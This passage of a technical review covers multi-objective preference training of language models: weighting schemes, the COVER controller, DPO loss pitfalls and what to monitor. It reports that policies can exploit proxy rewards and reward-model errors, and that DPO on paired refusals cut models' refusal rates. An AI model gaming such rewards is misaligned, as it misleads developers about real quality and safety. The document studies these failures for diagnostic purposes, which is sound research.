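Lu and Jiang report results in an appendix on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset in their study closest to helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested only equal fixed weights and COVER on it, with one run of each using the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Objective | Start | Equal fixed weights | COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
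| Helpfulness | 0.390 | 0.717 | 0.742 |
| Conciseness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither run showed interference, but the rewards are poor measures of human preferences. A toxicity classifier measured harmlessness by detecting toxic language, so a polite answer that helps someone commit a crime could score well. The harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training, which left almost no room to improve. The helpfulness reward measured word count up to 120 words, so a model could score 0.717 by writing 86 words in reply to everything.

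COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, from a third of the total to about 71%, although harmlessness had no room left to improve. This barely lowered the final scores, because a reward that is the same for every answer does not affect the update. With a noisier harmlessness reward, the same increase could have made the model more cautious for no benefit. The PKU-SafeRLHF results from GAPO are better evidence about preferences, because the rewards there come from annotators' labels.

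### Why the 2025 and 2026 results differ

Lu is the first author of both papers, and the mathematics rewards are the same, but the conclusions differ partly because the papers measure different things. In 2025, Lu and colleagues averaged over the best trade-offs found at any point in a run, so a model that later lost accuracy could still contribute good early checkpoints. In 2026, Lu and Jiang measured how far each objective had fallen by the end of the run. A developer who saves checkpoints and chooses one using validation data could avoid much of the decline, though an early checkpoint may not yet be concise or clear.

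The base model is probably the more important reason. The main 2025 experiments used Qwen3-8B. In the 2026 study, the base version of that model also improved on every objective, and its accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on one dataset and from 0.49 to 0.95 on another. Accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B still fell from 0.67 to 0.51 with the gradient-based weights. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.50 to 0.38 and Ministral-8B from 0.74 to 0.51. In the 2025 paper, Lu and colleagues found that shorter responses reduced accuracy on the same Llama and Ministral models, and that dynamic weights brought only limited gains.

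The strongest evidence for dynamic weights in the 2026 study comes from Qwen3-1.7B, where equal fixed weights lost 0.20 of accuracy from the peak while most dynamic methods kept improving. But each method was run only once, and the fixed-weight run showed no interference under GRPO. On the Qwen2.5 base model, MGDA lost 0.42 of accuracy, three times as much as equal fixed weights did. The claim that dynamic weights consistently dominate therefore doesn't hold across base models. Dynamic weights may still help a model that can improve on all its objectives at once, mainly by shortening its answers or speeding up training.

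Lu and Jiang offer a theoretical explanation for the role of the base model. They prove that training converges reliably if a certain constant is positive, and this constant grows with the odds $p/(1-p)$ of the policy producing the best response. These odds are tiny for a long response. For example, a 100-token response has a probability of about 0.00003 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. The condition may therefore fail for strong and weak models alike. The constant also depends on quantities that take too much computation to calculate for a modern language model. A training method they based on the theory brought no clear gain.

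A simpler explanation for the lost accuracy is that some models may stop writing out the working they need. Qwen3-8B's responses shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650 and it kept its accuracy, whereas the other large models' responses shortened to about 100 tokens and they lost some accuracy. Among the runs on the Qwen2.5 base model, smooth Tchebycheff and the Lagrangian method ended with the highest accuracy, 0.44, and their responses were three to four times as long as COVER's. If this explanation is right, rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct, as in the GDPO experiments, might help more than changing the weights.

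## What training losses and rewards reveal

Developers see losses and rewards from the first training step, long before a judge scores any answers. If they could use these numbers to predict which weighting would do better on new prompts, they could skip most of the expensive sweeps.

### One model, two losses

The weighted loss that training minimises is the wrong number to compare across different weightings, although it is the easiest to plot. It changes with the weights even when the model stays the same. For example, a model with a helpfulness loss of 0.5 and a harmlessness loss of 0.7 has a weighted loss of 0.60 under equal weights and 0.54 under weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

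Dynamic weights cause this problem even within a single run. If the two losses fall to 0.48 and 0.68 while Group DRO moves the weights from 0.5 each to 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted loss rises from 0.60 to 0.66 even though both objectives have improved. MGDA can have the opposite effect, because it moves weight towards objectives that are nearly solved. Changing weights can distort weighted rewards in the same way.

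Only the unweighted loss or reward of each objective is comparable between weightings, and DPO losses are comparable only if $\beta$ is also the same. For example, if a policy's log-probability ratio between the preferred and rejected responses has risen by 2 since the start of training, the DPO loss on that pair is 0.60 with $\beta=0.1$ and 0.31 with $\beta=0.5$.

Even a fair comparison of training losses leaves out the generalisation gap. In the Romanian translation runs, for instance, the training losses did not show that one weighting was best for both languages on test data. In preference training, there is the further problem that the DPO loss does not measure the quality of the model's answers, even when the developer computes it on held-out pairs.

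### Lower loss without better ranking

One might expect a model with a low DPO loss to give preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, show why it often doesn't. The loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly starts with a handicap. Let $c$ be the log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the preferred one under the reference model. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly only if its loss on the pair is at most

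$$-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $c=10$, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.31 before the ranking changes. A gap of 10 is not extreme, since it takes a difference of only 0.1 per token over 100 tokens. With $c=30$, the loss has to fall below 0.05. If the reference model instead favours the preferred response by 10, the ranking stays correct until the loss exceeds 1.31. A pair with a loss of 0.5 can therefore have the wrong ranking while a pair with a loss of 1.0 has the right one.

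Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF and found that the loss fell steadily, mostly because the model became more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly. At the lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Public models show the same weakness. Zephyr-7B, trained with DPO, correctly ranked 42% of the pairs in one validation set, or 54% after adjusting for length. Perfectly optimising the DPO loss would have brought both figures close to 100% at typical values of $\beta$.

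Better ranking doesn't guarantee better answers either. Early in the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss was still falling on both training and test pairs, so a validation loss would not have shown the decline.

### Where the probability goes

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, say the mismatch arises because the DPO loss is computed on the dataset's responses, while the win rate depends on the responses the policy generates. Suppose a prompt has a good response A, a mediocre response B and a terrible response C, and the dataset only compares A with B. With $\beta=1$, the losses are as follows.

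| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Policy 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Policy 2 has the lowest loss because it gives A nine times as often as B, yet it gives the terrible response 90% of the time. It would also do best on held-out pairs that compare similar responses.

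Policy 2 is an extreme case of likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls but the probability of the preferred response falls too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The probability of the preferred word fell by 0.21 to 0.96. The largest fall came when Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", and it was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as "yes". But when OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

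This happens because the two answers are similar. A DPO step moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors that represent the two words. If the words are similar, their vectors mostly cancel out, and the remaining difference can point towards a third word with a different meaning.

Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses in which refusals were always preferred to compliance. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. As the DPO loss fell, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on test prompts. If a developer's harmlessness data consist largely of paired refusals, a larger weight on harmlessness might therefore lower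 the harmlessness loss while making the model less safe. This extrapolates from models trained on only one objective.

Before training, a developer can look for pairs likely to lower the probability of the preferred response. For each pair, Razin and colleagues sum the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred response to get $a$ and over those of the rejected response to get $b$, then compute $\langle a,b\rangle-\|a\|^2$. On subsets of UltraFeedback, higher scores were associated with larger falls in the probability of preferred responses, while training on low-scoring subsets raised it. Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals.

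A fall in the probability of preferred responses during training isn't always a bad sign. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that this probability falls on test data as well as training data. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises a response's probability when the response wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies, and lowers it when the response wins less often. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note that developers often train the reference model on the preferred responses first. Those responses then resemble the reference model's own output, so their average probability has to fall as the policy moves away from that model. In their experiments, win rates rose at first as this probability fell, and declined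 only after it had fallen further.

### Over-optimisation

A learned reward can mislead too, because reinforcement learning searches for responses that score highly, whether or not they are good. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Bai and colleagues saw an example when their split preference models began to disagree after about 150,000 samples.

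When training uses several reward models, each weight multiplies its model's errors as well as its useful signal. Other things being equal, a larger weight on harmlessness increases the reward the policy gets from exploiting errors in the harmlessness reward model. The reward curve for the most heavily weighted objective may therefore be the least reliable.

DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence from the reference model increased, win rates rose and then fell. With weak KL penalties, the models did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data. A formula from earlier work on reward models fits the curve well:

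$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If both are positive, performance peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$.

This matters when comparing weightings because some move the policy faster than others. If two weightings have the same effect at any given KL divergence, the faster one will look better before the peak and worse after it. A developer who compares them only at the end of training could mistake a difference in speed for a difference in the weights.

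### Plots of training loss against win rate

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted the training loss of their models against the win rate. For DPO, training loss and implicit reward accuracy both had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO, one of the other losses, showed a weak positive correlation between reward accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. The correlation disappeared among models of the same size.

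Zhang and Ranganath found a clearer link in reinforcement learning. They trained Pythia-2.8B in 72 settings that varied the dataset, the form of the objective, the KL penalty $\beta$ and the source of the preference estimates. Lower training loss was associated with a higher test win rate (rank test, p = 0.00008), but $\beta$ had no significant relationship with the win rate.

That link may be weaker when a developer compares only sensible weightings. Average win rates ranged from 34% to 70%, so some runs had failed, and a training loss can reveal a failed run more easily than a two-point difference between successful ones. The same judge also labelled the training preferences and scored the answers, which makes the reward less likely to diverge from the win rate.

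Neither study varied the weights on several objectives, and no published study seems to plot per-objective training losses against held-out win rates for different weightings. The experiments by Vári-Kakas and colleagues would be a good basis for such a plot because they have a separate DPO loss and win rate for each quality.

Liu and Yan (2026) provide the closest substitute in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*. They trained with DPO on one preference while tracking a second criterion, such as length. They varied the weight on conflict pairs, in which the preferred response is worse on the second criterion. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on HelpSteer2, where the preference is for helpfulness and the second criterion favours shorter responses.

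| Average weight on conflict pairs | Probability of the preferred response | Expected length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.454 | 1,227 |
| 0 | 0.489 | 1,182 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 1,212 |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 0.566 | 1,247 |

A developer who watched only the first measure would choose ordinary DPO and miss the increase in length. Both measures use the relative probabilities of the two responses in each training pair, so neither measures the new answers a model writes.

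Liu and Yan also derive a warning that needs no training. Let $p$ be the share of conflict pairs. Let $\Delta_{\text{conf}}$ be the average amount by which the preferred response is worse on the second criterion in those pairs, and $\Delta_{\text{match}}$ the average amount by which it is better in the rest. To first order, ordinary DPO will worsen the second criterion if

$$\rho=\frac{(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{match}}}{p\,\Delta_{\text{conf}}}<1.$$

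If the preferred response is 100 characters longer in 60% of pairs and 120 characters shorter in the other 40%, $\rho$ is 0.8. DPO should then make responses longer unless the developer reduces the average weight on conflict pairs to about 0.8.

The prediction was right on all six datasets, but five of them showed a decline, so always predicting a decline would have been right on five. The estimated balancing weight was less accurate. It was 0.71 on HelpSteer2, against a measured value of about 0.76, and 0.80 on a mathematics dataset, against about 0.50.

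### The covariance law

In reinforcement learning, a developer can make a similar calculation from the policy's own responses and repeat it at every step. Lu and Jiang derive it from the idealised training step introduced earlier, in which $s$ is a response's weighted reward and $\eta$ is the step size. For a small $\eta$, the new probability of a response $y$ is about $\pi(y\mid x)\,(1+\eta(s(y)-\bar s))$, where $\bar s$ is the average weighted reward for the prompt. Averaging objective $m$'s reward $r_m$ over the new probabilities gives the change in its expected value:

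$$\Delta J_m=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}(r_m,s)\big]+O(\eta^2).$$

An objective therefore improves, to first order, if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on that objective.

Take the earlier choice between a long, correct solution and a short, wrong answer, with weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on conciseness. If $q$ is the probability of the short answer, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is

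$$q(1-q)\,(1-0)\,(0.4-0.6)=-0.2\,q(1-q).$$

| Step | Probability of the short answer | Accuracy | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.050 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.021 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.004 |

With $\eta=1$, the law predicts that the first step will reduce accuracy by 0.050, and the exact reduction is 0.0498. Swapping the two weights would change the covariance to +0.050, and accuracy would rise. By step 20, the covariance is close to zero because the policy has almost stopped producing long solutions. A small covariance can therefore mean that an objective has already collapsed, so the covariance is most useful as a warning early in training.

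Lu and Jiang extend the law to the clipped updates of PPO and GRPO, assuming that clipping removes only a small part of the gradient. They then compare the covariance on training prompts with changes in test scores. The table shows their results under equal fixed weights.

| Objective | Training prompts with negative covariance | Change in test score from start to end |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval helpfulness | 42% | −0.04 |
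| PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness | 44% | 0.00 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | 29% | +0.33 |
| XSum coverage | 2% | −0.19 |
| MBPP pass rate | 0% | −0.14 |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 0% | +0.34, after falling 0.14 from its peak |
| GSM8K accuracy | 0% | +0.77 |

IFEval helpfulness, which is a word count, is the only declining objective whose decline was predicted. That prediction rested solely on the large share of prompts with negative covariance. The average covariance was slightly positive, at 0.0003, so the law itself predicted a small improvement. The decline was also small compared with its standard deviation of 0.03 across three seeds.

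On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness and helpfulness both had slightly negative average covariances, which wrongly suggested that both would fall. Harmlessness was already near its maximum and didn't change, while helpfulness rose. Averages this close to zero are probably weak evidence of either a rise or a fall.

The declines that the law failed to predict are more serious. XSum coverage and the MBPP pass rate both fell even though almost no covariances were negative. Lu and Jiang explain that the law describes only a single update. But if the covariance is positive at nearly every step, the predicted changes should still add up to an improvement. The decline must come from something the law leaves out, such as large steps, differences between training and test prompts, or training on one prompt changing the answers to others.

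### COVER

Lu and Jiang built their controller, COVER, on this signal. At each step, it does the following:

1. For each prompt, compute the covariance between an objective's reward and the clipped weight that each sampled response receives in the update, and average it over the batch.
2. Update a moving average $\bar c_m$ of these values.
3. If $\bar c_m$ is below a target $c_m^*$, raise the logarithm of the objective's weight by $\eta_\lambda(c_m^*-\bar c_m)$. Otherwise, leave the weight alone.

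The calculation needs no separate gradients, so it adds almost no computation. For example, with a target of 0.40, a moving average of 0.10 and $\eta_\lambda=0.005$, the logarithm of the weight rises by 0.0015 per step. After 1,000 steps the weight is 4.5 times as large, which would raise one of three equal objectives from 33% of the total to 69%.

The next table shows how the target for accuracy affected Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, averaged over three seeds.

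| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The highest target raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, less than halfway to the 0.535 that training on accuracy alone achieved. It also lowered conciseness by 0.10 and made responses about 60% longer.

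The gain may not come from the covariance signal. The moving average for accuracy normally stayed between 0.05 and 0.16. With a target of 0.15, which is within that range, COVER responded to the signal but didn't help. The average didn't reach targets of 0.20 or above, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step. Raising the weight at a preset rate or using a larger fixed weight might have worked just as well.

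On IFEval, Lu and Jiang tested fixed weights equal to COVER's average weights. COVER followed more instructions, scoring 0.714 against 0.676, and they conclude that the timing of its weight changes matters. But the average weights were 0.34, 0.35 and 0.31, almost the same as equal weights, which scored 0.693. If such a small change in fixed weights can move the score by 0.017, COVER's lead of 0.038 is weak evidence that timing matters.

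COVER helped most where an objective declined slowly. On MBPP, the pass rate fell by 0.090 with COVER, rather than 0.141, while conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. On XSum, coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, before the weights had changed much, and ended as low as it did without COVER. COVER can't distinguish a plateau from a decline. On GSM8K, it raised the weight on accuracy in 77% of steps, mostly after accuracy had levelled off near its maximum, though this did little harm.

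The best target also depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449. A target of 0.40, which was best for the smaller model, gave an average accuracy of 0.160 at step 210, compared with 0.307 under equal weights. A developer would have to find the target by scoring models on validation prompts, which a training signal was supposed to make unnecessary.

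### What to monitor

The measurements answer different questions, so a developer may need more than one.

| Measurement | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Per-objective training loss or reward | An objective that training has neglected or failed to optimise | Overfitting, displaced probability and exploited reward models |
| Gradient conflict | A step that will trade one training loss against another | Declines that build up without conflict |
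| Covariance with the combined score | An objective that the current weights are pushing down | Sudden collapses and declines with positive covariance |
| Per-objective validation score | A decline in answers to new prompts, whatever its cause | Small differences and errors that the judge shares with the training signal |

Measuring gradient conflict would have given little warning of falling accuracy in Lu and Jiang's experiments. On the three models they checked, the cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly zero or positive and moved towards zero during training, even where accuracy was falling.

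Only the validation score measures how well the model generalises, but the training losses can help explain a poor score. If harmlessness is poor on validation prompts and its training loss is still high, a larger weight or longer training may help. If its training loss is already low, more weight could make things worse, and the developer should check the preference pairs, the reward model or the KL divergence instead.

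Developers have to validate during training, not just at the end, because DPO models can peak a quarter of the way through the data. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss. A developer needs about 5,000 independent prompts per model for a two-point difference between win rates near 50% to equal two standard errors, or fewer if both models answer the same prompts. Some objectives also give a weaker signal than others. When Vári-Kakas and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the honesty of Gemma's answers, about 47% of comparisons were ties, probably because many creative prompts involve no factual claims.
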